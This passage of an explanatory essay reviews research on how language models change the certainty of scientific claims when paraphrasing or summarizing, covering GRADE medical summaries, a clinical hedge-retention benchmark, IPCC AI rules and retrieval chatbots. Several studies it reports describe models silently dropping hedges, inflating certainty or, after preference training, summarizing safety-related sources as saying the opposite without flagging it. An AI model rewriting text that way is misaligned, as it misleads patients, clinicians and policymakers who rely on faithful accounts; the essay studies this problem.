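When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the models added unsupported qualifications. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to make a paragraph "scientifically accurate", with no mention of reviewers, about 80% of the effect returned. A drafter who asks a model to check an IPCC paragraph for accuracy could get back doubts that the author team never expressed. Polishing looks safer, but the researchers were looking for added doubt, so a polished paragraph might still have gained certainty.

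### Why models change the certainty

Belem and colleagues discuss three possible causes without settling on one. The first is genre. Science journalism often drops hedges, and a model trained on a lot of it may do the same when told to write like a journalist. This fits the finding that news rewriting inflated certainty more than paraphrasing did, even after the researchers adjusted for length and similarity of meaning. But human-written news changed certainty much less often than the models' versions did, so the models were doing more than copying an average journalist. Genre also can't easily explain the changes in plain paraphrases of scientific findings, where the natural style to copy is academic prose, which has plenty of hedges.

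Another possible cause is post-training, in which developers adjust a model after it has learned from a large body of text, often using people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer confident answers, the model may learn to sound confident. Earlier research on question answering found that a preference for strong wording appeared after post-training. Peters and Chin-Yee offer a similar explanation for broad summaries. Neither team compared the same model before and after post-training.

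Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a different kind of error in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote pairs of documents that differed in only one claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other, and asked for summaries. Tulu 3 70B is an open model whose developers released its intermediate stages. At first, the faithfulness of its summaries differed by 4.2 percentage points between the two versions. After a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the gap was 31.2 points.

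Changes in hedging made up a minority of the added errors. On safety-related claims such as health misinformation, the share of summaries that reported the opposite of the source without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that only hedged the claim rose from 2.3% to 4.9%. The experiment shows that preference training can make a model less faithful to texts that conflict with that training, but it doesn't show whether the same training turns "may" into "is". The added caution in recent GPT models suggests that post-training can raise or lower expressed certainty, depending on what developers reward.

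Belem and colleagues found little support for the third candidate, that a model strengthens findings it rates as true and weakens those it rates as doubtful. They asked each model to assess the scientific findings, compared the answers with the changes in certainty, and found no meaningful relationship (a correlation of about −0.1).

This appears to contradict Zahraei and colleagues, as well as the 2024 experiments in which models gave "possible" a much lower number in false statements, but the difference is probably due to the materials. Those studies used claims that were plainly false or that the model had strong reasons to reject, whereas models have firm beliefs about few published findings on sleep quality or tumor growth. When Zahraei and colleagues used disputed political and historical claims, on which models have no settled view, the summaries were nearly always faithful. Prior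 belief therefore does not explain everyday inflation of certainty well, but it may still matter when a judgment contradicts what a model has learned.

### Abstracts as a source of overconfidence

A model can also take on too much certainty from the text it reads. Many research articles are behind paywalls, so a tool that answers questions about science may have only the abstracts. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, read full articles from eight journals and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the discussion stated the result most weakly. The sections differed little in the humanities and social science journals.

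Thelwall infers that a model relying on abstracts would be overconfident, but didn't test any answers based on them. All the ratings also came from one model, which may rate short, compressed prose as more confident than it is. The inference is still reasonable because, as with summaries of the IPCC's reports, a faithful rewrite of a slanted text will keep its slant.

Machine learning abstracts contain fewer hedges than they did a few years ago. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) counted ten kinds of hedge, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", in the abstracts of 44,946 papers from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. The rate fell by 22.8% after the release of ChatGPT, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The average abstract is 177 words long, so this is a fall from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate"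 and "prove" stayed level.

Two of the four conferences appear in the data only after ChatGPT's release, so part of the overall fall in hedges could come from the changed mix of conferences. ICLR and NeurIPS are better evidence because they have papers from both periods. Hedges fell by 20.7% at ICLR and 31.1% at NeurIPS.

Jang and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with models removing caution as they edit. Direct editing is unlikely to be the whole cause. They cite an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If the same share applied to these papers, the modified abstracts would have had to lose nearly all their hedges to produce a 22.8% fall. The true share may well be higher in machine learning, and it has probably grown since. But hedging was already declining before ChatGPT, according to a count Thelwall cites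 of articles in the journal *Science* from 1997 to 2021.

### Ordinary hedges and defined terms

None of these experiments used text written to an official scale, and models may preserve a defined term more easily than an ordinary hedge. "May" has many near-equivalents, and no table defines how strong each one is. An italicized *very likely* followed by a confidence level in parentheses looks more like a technical term, so a model might copy it unchanged, as it would a unit of measurement. In one example from Belem and colleagues, a model reworded most of a sentence about villages where people live alongside macaques but kept the word "likely". If the italics are lost in copying, though, a defined term looks much like any other hedge.

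Certainty distortion would be a poor measure for texts that use standardized uncertainty terms. It counts a change from "show" to "prove", which affects no defined term, but it could miss a change from "very likely" to "likely" or record it as slight, even though that change puts the finding in a different band. Because the vocabulary is fixed, a checker can compare the term in each finding with the term in its rewritten version, without asking anyone which text sounds more confident. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, similarly checks whether each diagnosis keeps its original level of uncertainty.

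## Medical evidence summaries and clinical reports

Medicine already has fixed wording that a checker could compare term by term. It comes from GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence about a treatment's effect on a particular outcome. Reviewers rate the certainty as high, moderate, low or very low, and lower the rating for problems such as biased studies, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, or trials whose patients differ from the people the review is about. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, requires a plain-language summary with each review, and several teams have used language models to write these summaries.

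### Sentences with a rating built in

*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) contains standard sentences that combine the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence for it. The writer picks the certainty level, judges the size of the effect and takes a sentence from the matching cell of the template. The table shows part of the template, filled in for the effect of a treatment X on falls.

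| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction in falls | X reduces falls slightly | X results in little to no difference in falls |
| Moderate | X likely results in a large reduction in falls | X likely reduces falls slightly | X likely results in little to no difference in falls |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction in falls | X may reduce falls slightly | X may result in little to no difference in falls |
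| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on falls | (same sentence) | (same sentence) |

Writers may use "probably" instead of "likely", and "the evidence suggests" instead of "may".

GRADE statements of high-certainty evidence have no hedge, so a plain verb itself signals high certainty. If a model cuts "likely" from "X likely reduces falls", the sentence still follows GRADE wording but presents moderate-certainty evidence as high-certainty. Very low certainty can also be expressed as "X may reduce falls but the evidence is very uncertain", and if the model cuts the second half, the sentence presents the evidence as low-certainty instead.

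Santesso and colleagues use a review of free cataract surgery to show why summaries should report the certainty of the evidence. Waiving the fees nearly doubled uptake, but the certainty was low because the evidence was indirect and the estimate imprecise (the increase could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 231%). A health ministry that read only "waiving fees increases uptake" would not know how weak the evidence was.

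The choice of words was partly a matter of taste. In a survey, mostly of specialists in review methods, 52% of respondents rejected "likely" for low-certainty evidence, and half rejected "appears", which some thought sounded supernatural. "Suggests" had the highest rejection rate, at 57%, but the team kept it in the template despite having planned to revise any wording that more than 40% found unacceptable. Ordinary English doesn't settle which words go with which level of certainty, so a model can't infer these assignments from it.

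### "Likely" without a probability

In a GRADE sentence, "likely" means that the evidence is of moderate certainty, and the word has no assigned probability range. Santesso and colleagues explain that such a range can't be calculated. A confidence interval reflects sample size and the variation in the data, but not biased studies or unpublished trials, which would widen the interval by an unknown amount.

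A model that rewrites "vitamin D likely reduces falls" as "there is at least a 66% chance that vitamin D reduces falls" confuses the two scales by applying the IPCC's definition to a GRADE term. Copying "likely" unchanged into an IPCC-style report has a similar effect, because the word then denotes a probability of 66–100% and implies a better evidence rating than the medical reviewers gave the finding. "May" loses its defined meaning when copied this way, since it marks low certainty in GRADE but is an undefined hedge in IPCC reports.

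Patients can also misread "likely" as their own chance of benefiting. Suppose 20 in 1,000 older people break a hip each year and a treatment cuts that risk by 16%. The treatment would then prevent about three fractures per 1,000 people each year. Even if the evidence for that effect were of high certainty, almost everyone who took the treatment would see no difference.

The public may misunderstand GRADE wording even when a summary keeps it intact. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2024) reports two randomized trials in which adults read about a study of whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. With GRADE wording, 33% of American and 42% of Norwegian readers understood how uncertain the benefit was. With a plain-language statement of the uncertainty, the figures were 37% and 53%, and with no explicit statement they were 21% and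 42%. Each group had only 71 to 99 people, too few to firmly establish a difference between GRADE and plain wording. The results suggest that a lay summary may need an explanation beside the template sentence.

### Summaries written by models

In an early feasibility study, *The use of a large language model to create plain language summaries*, Ovelman, Kugley and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 2 the executive summaries of 10 evidence reviews produced for a US health agency. Three of its summaries reported the results accurately, four had minor errors and three had major ones. All three with major errors included a total number of participants that wasn't in the source, probably because the researchers' follow-up prompt asked for that number whenever the first draft lacked it. The scoring form covered accuracy, completeness and readability but had no item for the strength of the evidence.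 A badly misstated certainty rating could have counted as a misleading result, but the study doesn't report such errors separately.

Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025), in *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, came closer to measuring what happens to the rating. They had ChatGPT-4 rewrite 275 abstracts of Cochrane cancer reviews with three prompts and sorted the rewrites by how conclusive they were. The categories matched those of the original abstracts under all three prompts.

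This is encouraging, but the categories were too broad to catch most changes in GRADE terms. "Conclusive" covered both moderate and high-quality evidence, so a summary that changed "likely reduces" to "reduces" would have stayed in the same category. ChatGPT's summaries also scored higher on a word-count measure of confident, expert-sounding language, at between 67 and 80, compared with a median of 50 for the published summaries.

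For *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (2025), Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker had ChatGPT-4o summarize the abstracts of 18 recent reviews. Thirteen assessors rated these summaries and the published ones without knowing who had written them. The median readability score was 10 out of 10 for ChatGPT's summaries and 8 for the human ones. The assessors considered 64% of ChatGPT's summaries good enough to submit, compared with 36% of the human ones.

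Two of the assessors, both members of a Cochrane editorial group and co-authors of the study, also applied a quality checklist. The item most closely related to certainty was whether a summary sufficiently described the limitations of the evidence. ChatGPT's summaries met this criterion in 64% of assessments and the human-written ones in 36%. The comparison favored the model because the researchers had based both its prompt and the checklist on Cochrane's guidance, which the human authors may not have followed. The researchers didn't measure whether each summary kept its GRADE ratings, and a summary can describe the limitations well but still change "may" to "probably".

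The largest comparison is a randomized trial by Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026), *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*. The researchers assigned 465 adults to read either three summaries that people produced with ChatGPT and then checked, or the three published summaries of the same reviews. Average comprehension was 88.9% with the AI-assisted versions and 89.0% with the published ones, and trust was also about equal.

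According to the trial's 2025 protocol, the researchers planned to choose reviews with different levels of certainty and to ask readers about limitations as well as topic, aims, methods, findings and how current the evidence was. Readers' understanding of certainty could therefore affect the score, but an average over all the questions can't show how much. The published summary of results gives no separate figure for whether the certainty ratings were preserved. The checkers also corrected numerical errors before anyone took part, so the result applies to model drafts that have been carefully edited, not to raw drafts.

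In guidance published in the *Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews*, Flemyng and colleagues (2025) ask authors to declare when AI has suggested certainty ratings or drafted text on the overall strength of evidence. Such a declaration may at least help readers find the ratings and passages to check.

### From "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia"

Doctors' notes on individual patients have no equivalent of the GRADE template. They contain many unstandardized hedges, such as "suspicious for" and "cannot exclude", that guide decisions about tests and treatment. The June 2026 benchmark *Possible or Definite?* measures whether models keep these hedges. It draws on 1,200 extracts and reports from hospital discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. It uses a rule-based program to pair uncertainty cues with the diagnoses or findings they apply to, and sorts 9,184 pairs into five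 levels.

| Level | Example cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "negative for" | 3,233 |
| Probable | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possible | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "too small to characterize" | 467 |
| Not asserted | "rule out", "?" | 706 |

Three models summarized the text in a brief handoff note for the next clinician and revised it into plain language for a patient. The baseline prompt described only the task. The guarded prompt added instructions to use nothing beyond the source, to preserve meaning and detail, and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones.

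The researchers scored five things:

- Target retention is the share of all source pairs whose diagnosis appears in the new text. The other four measures use only these retained diagnoses.
- Uncertainty retention is the share that keep their original level.
- Certainty assertion is the share that lose the cue entirely, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia".
- Partial certainty is the share that move toward certainty but keep some hedge.
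- Over-hedging is the share that become less certain.

The table shows the first three, with the baseline result before the arrow and the guarded result after it.

| Task and model | Diagnosis retained | Level kept | Cue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% |
| Summarization, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% |
| Summarization, GPT-OSS 120B | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% |
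| Revision, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% → 37% | 34% → 43% | 45% → 40% |
| Revision, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% → 48% | 39% → 46% | 43% → 37% |
| Revision, GPT-OSS 120B | 48% → 51% | 38% → 48% | 43% → 34% |

With the baseline prompt, 38% to 45% of the retained diagnoses lost their uncertainty cue. In 4% to 6%, the wording shifted partway toward certainty, and about 1% to 2% were over-hedged. A standard text-similarity measure scored every condition between 82% and 86%, so it would have barely registered the problem.

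Guarded prompting raised uncertainty retention by 12 to 19 percentage points in summaries, but only by 7 to 10 points in revisions. The hedging instruction may not explain the whole increase, since the same prompt asked models to preserve detail and they also retained more diagnoses. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all source pairs that were retained with their uncertainty. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this share ranges from 11% in baseline revisions to 42% in guarded summaries. Many of the missing diagnoses aren't errors, though, because a short note is supposed to leave things out.

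The researchers attribute revision's weaker results to its audience. Handoff notes are for clinicians, who expect hedges, whereas rewriting for patients encourages a model to simplify. That is probably part of the reason, but the scoring may also account for some of the gap. More than a third of the pairs are plain negations. A model that changes "negative for pneumonia" to "you do not have pneumonia" preserves the meaning, but "do not have" isn't on the benchmark's cue list. The paper describes how the scoring found diagnoses in the new text but not how it determined their level. If it relied on the same list, it would have counted many good plain-language negations as lost cues.

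The totals also suggest a problem with the scoring. The four outcomes for a retained diagnosis should add up to 100%, but they leave 7% to 10% unaccounted for in summaries and 12% to 16% in revisions. Other research, including tests by Belem and colleagues on whole X-ray reports, points to lower error rates. Clinicians in 38 studies generally rated the accuracy of simplified radiology reports highly, according to *LLMs simplify radiology reports for patients*, an account of a 2026 review. The direction of the benchmark's errors and the benefit of the guarded prompt are believable, but 38% to 45% is more likely an upper estimate than a typical rate of dangerous rewrites.

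In a separate test, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash definitions of the five levels, and it classified 78% of 500 cues correctly. It was nearly perfect on absent conditions and weakest on "possible", which it had trouble distinguishing from neighboring levels. The researchers infer that models can recognize uncertainty but don't prioritize it when they rewrite. The improvement from guarded prompting is consistent with this, although labeling one short snippet is much easier than condensing a long document.

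### What a checker can do with a template

Even *Possible or Definite?* grades freely worded hedges inconsistently. Its main text lists "suspicious for" as a cue for "probable", but its appendix lists it under "possible". The appendix also lists "could be" under two different levels.

Whole summaries are no easier to classify. In *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness Using Transformer-Based Models*, Mijatović (2026) had GPT-4o sort 213 recent Cochrane summaries as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 74%, while always answering "inconclusive" would have scored 52%. The human-written summaries were part of the difficulty. In an older set of 4,405, experts had classified 63% as unclear, though that category also includes reviews that found no eligible studies.

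The usual alternative is to have a model judge the text. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has the model check, among other things, whether a summary overstates a conclusion by omitting hedges. The model has to rely on its own interpretation of how strong a word like "suggests" is. A simpler checklist item in *Gavel* (2026) covers only whether a summary states a certainty level, so a summary that states the wrong level would pass.

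Reviews that use GRADE have summary-of-findings tables, which record the certainty of the evidence for each outcome, as HIFA's summary of a 2025 *BMJ* article explains. A checker can therefore look up the rating for an outcome, find the sentence about that outcome in the model's draft, and compare its wording with the short list of permitted forms. If the table gives moderate certainty and the draft says "X reduces falls slightly", the check fails because that wording is for high-certainty evidence. The comparison also catches a missing "slightly" if the reviewers have recorded how large they judged the effect to be.

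The original rating has to be available, because a model probably can't reconstruct it from the sentence. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models to grade clinical claims without showing them the evidence, and they did no better than chance. The test was harsh, because about 96% of the claims came from one database of trials, and their labels reflected how each trial ranked on a risk-of-bias score. A doctor couldn't have guessed that ranking from the claim either.

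A template check won't detect a wrong number, or a missing comparison treatment when the rest of the sentence is correct. It also depends on writers accepting some repetition. GRADEpro, the software that many reviewers use to build their tables, can already generate the standard sentence from the size of the effect and the certainty rating. Santesso and colleagues warn that applying the template automatically could produce a monotonous list of statements. An editor might then ask a language model to vary the wording, but only a few of the possible variations, such as "probably" for "likely", would convey the same certainty rating.

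## The IPCC's choices about AI and chatbots built on its reports

IPCC authors have no template sentences like GRADE's, so anyone who uses a model on their text needs another way to protect the defined terms. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026), in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, distinguish three possible uses of AI: finding relevant studies, drafting the assessment and explaining the finished report. A search tool affects the evidence from which authors judge confidence. A drafting tool could set the confidence level itself, and a chatbot could omit it after authors and governments had agreed on it.

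### Finding the studies

The case for AI is strongest in searching the literature. In *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems, Workshop on Methods of Assessment*, a background paper for two IPCC workshops, Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) write that the climate literature doubles roughly every five to six years. About as many studies now appear each year as the IPCC assessed in its first four cycles combined.

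The IPCC's coverage of the literature has shrunk accordingly. The studies cited in its first assessment amounted to 60% of the climate studies in Web of Science, a large index of journals, compared with around 15% for the sixth, according to *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025). At the current rate, the literature would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6 over an assessment cycle of about seven years. If the next assessment cited as many studies as the sixth, it would cover only about 6% of the literature.

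A small share of the literature may still be a good selection. Al Khourdajie allows that authors may be concentrating on better papers, and many studies repeat others' findings. But authors rate confidence partly by the amount and consistency of the evidence, and they can't judge consistency across papers that nobody on the team has opened. An author who relies on familiar journals and colleagues also selects papers, often without recording the selection.

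Language barriers strengthen the case. In a survey cited by Buck and colleagues, non-native English speakers needed 91% more time to read papers and 51% more to write them. Search tools that match meanings across languages could find studies that an English keyword search would miss, and translation could help more authors participate fully. Buck and colleagues warn that a restrictive AI policy might look like one more barrier to researchers from developing countries.

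For this job, experts label a sample of papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a program called a classifier learns from them how to sort the rest. In a variant called active learning, the experts keep checking papers and the classifier learns from each new batch. A classifier writes no prose, so it can't turn "likely" into "will", but it can still skew a confidence level. If it tends to rank studies from Africa or South America too low, the evidence that reaches the authors may look more consistent than it is. Al Khourdajie asks how authors should allow for such biases when they rate the evidence, but doesn't offer a method.

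Al Khourdajie proposes two roles for the IPCC. As a "producer", it would run validated tools itself, for example to screen papers or map a field of research, but would not automate synthesis. This would require written protocols for choosing a tool, running it and checking its output. As an "assessor", the IPCC would treat an AI-made map or review in a journal like any other publication, so IPCC authors would need to be able to judge the method behind it.

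The two roles carry different duties. A producer has to answer for the tool's mistakes, whereas an assessor can give evidence from a weak method a lower rating. The IPCC could decline to be a producer, but it can hardly avoid being an assessor, since climate researchers already use AI widely in the work it assesses.

### Rules for drafting

The first product of the seventh assessment cycle will be a special report on climate change and cities. Its co-chairs and their technical support units have given authors a guidance note on AI, dated October 2025, which Skea and colleagues describe. Authors may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organizing datasets if they document and verify the work. They may not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. A seven-page table lists individual uses as permitted, prohibited or requiring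 caution. Every chapter team must declare its use of AI on a form, and support staff check all submitted material for AI use and plagiarism.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), one of the IPCC's two parent organizations, took a similar approach for the seventh edition of its *Global Environment Outlook* (GEO-7), requiring contributing experts to draft all text, research and graphics themselves. The table compares the two sets of rules, as Skea and colleagues summarize them, with their own paper.

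| | IPCC cities report, October 2025 | UNEP's GEO-7, 2023 draft guidance | IPCC workshop paper, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance for one report's authors | Guidance for GEO-7's experts | Briefing for participants, not endorsed by the IPCC |
| Drafting | No AI-written assessment text or summaries | No direct use of generated text | Leaves open which tasks suit AI |
| Permission and disclosure | A declaration for each chapter | UNEP's prior approval and public disclosure | Leaves the standard open |
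| Uncertainty terms | No specific rule in the summary | No specific rule in the summary | "AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings" |

UNEP's rule on permission is stricter than the IPCC's, because UNEP's experts needed approval before using AI at all. The IPCC's ban on using AI to draw conclusions presumably covers confidence levels, since they are part of the findings.

Editing and translation are harder to classify. The use cases in the IPCC's note include text refinement and translation support. An author might write a finding, ask a model to improve the English and paste the result back. This arguably respects a ban on AI-written assessment text, but the team could end up with "probably" where it had agreed on "likely". Even a paraphrase can change a sentence's certainty, and translation can shift the meaning a model gives to a phrase. Checking submissions for AI-written text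 wouldn't catch a changed term, because it looks the same whether a person or a model changed it. Authors would need to compare the likelihood terms and confidence levels before and after each permitted use.

Skea and colleagues argue that assigning an uncertainty label requires human judgment about the quality of the evidence, the mechanisms involved and expert knowledge that may not yet be published. They attribute AI systems' limitation in this task to their architecture, and write that incremental improvements won't remove it.

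That goes further than the evidence, since the tests of label assignment had no expert baseline and used models that are now out of date. Skea and colleagues also list "confidence calibration" among the possible IPCC uses of small language models, but they don't explain how this fits with their claim that AI can't assign confidence.

Responsibility is a better reason to leave the ratings to people. A confidence level records what a particular team of experts concluded. A model might predict that conclusion correctly, but its prediction wouldn't show that the experts had reached it.

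A model may influence the rating without anyone having decided to let it. Skea and colleagues ask how the IPCC can stop authors from accepting AI output by default when short of time. If a draft already includes *high confidence*, a tired team may well leave it there. Skea and colleagues also worry that judgment could shift from the people who know the subject best to those most comfortable with the tools.

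### Why a common policy needs the governments

The guidance for the cities report came from the people running it. Author teams and support units currently choose their own methods within the IPCC's procedures, so practice can vary between reports. Buck and colleagues point out that a comprehensive AI policy for the whole organization would need the consensus of its member governments.

They argue that this is a matter of substance as well as procedure. Governments have accepted the IPCC's account of climate science and don't usually reopen it in UN climate negotiations. Even if a model summarized the literature well, it might weaken that agreement, because part of the report's authority comes from the hundreds of people who worked it out together. A delegation that disliked a finding could blame it on the model.

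IPCC member governments approved a workshop on AI and other methods of assessment in February 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). The workshop took place a year later at the University of Reading, which reports that it and a companion workshop on diverse knowledge systems produced recommendations for the IPCC. These recommendations are not decisions, and the IPCC (2026) states in the companion workshop's report that readers should not infer any endorsement by the panel.

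In March 2026, governments postponed a review of the IPCC's principles and procedures that is supposed to take place every five years. Keating's *Q&A* (2026) dates the rulebook to 2013. Delegates at the same session could not approve the minutes of three earlier sessions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). Chile objected to "quantifiers" in the minutes, presumably words such as "many" and "some". The Netherlands suggested defining them better, which is roughly what Kent had proposed for likelihood words.

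The main dispute is over when to publish the seventh assessment. Governments failed to settle this for the sixth time in October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), which still treated how the IPCC might use AI as an open question. In early December, they agreed on a 2027 budget but deferred the talks on timing, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. Authors are already well into their drafts, so rules that co-chairs set for individual reports may matter more in this cycle than a policy from the full panel. Buck and colleagues expect outsiders to notice if the working groups adopt different rules.

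### How a chatbot answers from a report

Some readers already paste IPCC text into chatbots and ask what it means, and they have good reason to want help. The sixth assessment runs to about 8,000 pages, and a finding that isn't in a summary or the obvious chapter can be very hard to locate, as Al Khourdajie notes. A city engineer looking for one result on regional rainfall may never find it, especially if English isn't their first language. A chatbot that leads such a reader to the right page is an improvement, even if its wording is imperfect.

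ChatClimate is one of several chatbots built at least partly on IPCC reports. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up passages in a chosen set of documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. ChatClimate's main source is the sixth assessment, and its developers have tried to preserve references and confidence levels. A typical system of this kind works as follows:

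1. A program splits the reports into passages, often of a few hundred words, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When a user asks a question, the program converts it in the same way and selects the passages whose embeddings are closest.
3. The language model receives the question, the selected passages and some instructions, and writes an answer. Many systems add links to the passages.

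A label can go missing at every step. Take the invented sentence "Summer flow in the river will *likely* decline by 2050 (*medium confidence*)". A program that splits text after a fixed number of words could cut the sentence just before the parenthesis. Even if the program keeps the sentence whole, the footnote that defines "likely" will usually be in another passage. Without that definition, the model may fall back on its default meaning for the word.

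Retrieval can also fail less obviously, by returning the wrong passage. IPCC chapters describe many studies before giving an assessed conclusion, and often only the conclusion has a label. A question about the river might match a paragraph on one striking study more closely than it matches the conclusion based on all of them. If the system also holds older reports, it might return a "very high confidence" finding from 2007, when the phrase still had a numerical definition.

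The last step raises the rewriting problem again, and the user's question can make it worse. A user who asks "Will the river shrink?" invites a yes or a no. The model may also have to combine a high-confidence passage with a low-confidence one, and it is hard to fit both labels naturally into one smooth sentence. A link to the source helps a careful reader check the answer, but it can also make an altered claim look verified.

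| Step | How the label disappears | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The cut separates a finding from its label or its scale | Store each finding, label and definition together |
| Retrieval | The system picks an unlabeled passage or an outdated report | Search assessed conclusions first and show the report's date |
| Rewriting | The model drops, softens or merges labels | Quote key findings word for word |

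These losses multiply. Let *s* be the share of findings that keep their labels after splitting, *r* the share of those for which the system retrieves the labeled passage, and *w* the share of those whose label the model then copies correctly. The share of labels that reach the reader is

P = s × r × w

If *s* is 0.98, *r* is 0.90 and *w* is 0.75 (invented figures), then P is about 0.66, and about a third of the answers lack the right label. Perfect splitting would raise P only to about 0.68, but perfect copying would raise it to 0.88, so a developer should measure each step separately. A developer can't tell from an overall accuracy score which step lost the label, and the score may not fall at all if the rest of the answer is correct.

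### Which losses engineers can fix

Al Khourdajie divides the limits of language models into addressable ones, which better engineering may reduce, and inherent ones, which come from how current models work and call for governance and careful users. Simple factual errors are partly addressable, because retrieval gives the model a source to follow. The inherent limits include the tendency to produce plausible falsehoods and, in Al Khourdajie's view, the difficulty of preserving scientific meaning, including the calibrated terms.

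Al Khourdajie gives the example of a scientific debate with a majority and a minority view, which a model might summarize as unanimous because that wording is more probable. In an IPCC finding, that would overstate the level of agreement.

For likelihood terms, however, "inherent" seems too pessimistic. Al Khourdajie advises developers to extract key findings verbatim and keep their qualifiers. A program can copy "*likely* (*medium confidence*)" from a stored record without the model generating it, and another program can check that it is still there. These programs can't correct the explanation around the quotation. If a chatbot quotes the finding correctly and then adds, "so the city should plan for a drier river", the reader may still take the decline as settled, even though the label is intact.

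Al Khourdajie argues that labels are at risk but doesn't measure how often chatbots lose them. The essay's main evidence is an experiment in which specialized chatbots had trouble interpreting "acceleration" in IPCC texts. Because "acceleration" is a scientific concept and not a term on the uncertainty scale, the result is weak evidence of whether a chatbot would preserve "very likely". A more direct test would be to ask a chatbot one question about each of several hundred labeled findings and count the answers that give the right term. The test should include questions from people who don't know that the terms are defined, since they are the least likely to notice when one is missing.

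### An official chatbot and its rivals

Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues warn that AI intermediaries "risk diluting the IPCC's carefully chosen language around uncertainty and confidence". They ask whether the IPCC should offer its own chatbot. The IPCC can't prevent companies from building theirs, but an official tool could give people a more stable source of answers.

A language model might give slightly different answers to two policymakers who request a summary of permafrost projections, and a negotiation goes better when everyone has the same text. Developers can make the output more repeatable by setting the temperature to zero, but as Buck and colleagues point out, a model that misrepresents a finding will then misrepresent it consistently. An official chatbot that dropped "medium confidence" would do so under the IPCC's name, which could be worse than the same mistake in a commercial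 product.

The safest official tool would be an improved search function that reproduces paragraphs verbatim. Buck and colleagues consider this technically straightforward. It would keep the labels, but readers would still have to read the IPCC's dense prose, and those who don't read English would need a translation. A tool could go a little further by taking the likelihood terms from the IPCC's own translations, where they exist, and letting the model simplify only the text around them.

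Buck and colleagues also suggest that the IPCC prepare a dataset of its key statements, figures and confidence language for training AI. Developers could also use it for retrieval. Each record would contain both a finding and its confidence label, so splitting the text into passages could no longer separate them. This looks like the cheapest useful step, and it would improve chatbots that the IPCC doesn't control. They also mention licenses that would distinguish official tools from unofficial ones, though a license can't stop an unlicensed chatbot from using a public report.

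In one of Buck and colleagues' four scenarios for the years to 2030, people come to trust AI output more than human work. Groups with political or scientific agendas could then use models to produce "shadow versions" of an IPCC report from the same literature, and readers could choose the version they preferred. Buck and colleagues present this as a thought experiment, not a forecast.

The threat to the uncertainty vocabulary is that anyone can use its terms. A rival report could print *high confidence* after a sentence with no author team, review or rating of the evidence behind it, and the phrase would look exactly like the IPCC's. Publishing the scale more widely wouldn't help much, because the rival could cite it too. Readers would have to find out who had assigned the label, and how.

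Outside checks using AI could also help. A model that searched the same literature might find important studies the authors had missed. Governments could use AI to compare a Summary for Policymakers with the chapters beneath it, which might reveal the lean toward severity that human drafting seems to produce. Buck and colleagues raise the possibility that each chapter team would make an official AI version and explain where its own judgment differed. A team that had to explain why it chose "medium" where the AI version had "high" might write down reasons that the finished report now leaves out. Buck and colleagues warn that the exercise could exhaust and demoralize the authors, who already volunteer their time.

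## AI drafting in intelligence agencies

The rules for the IPCC's cities report bar authors from using AI to write assessment text. In contrast, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on April 9, 2026, that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that the CIA plans to build into its analysts' software. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the rules for how analysts reason and write. Key judgments are a report's main conclusions, where likelihood terms matter most, so the same tool could both choose those terms and check them.

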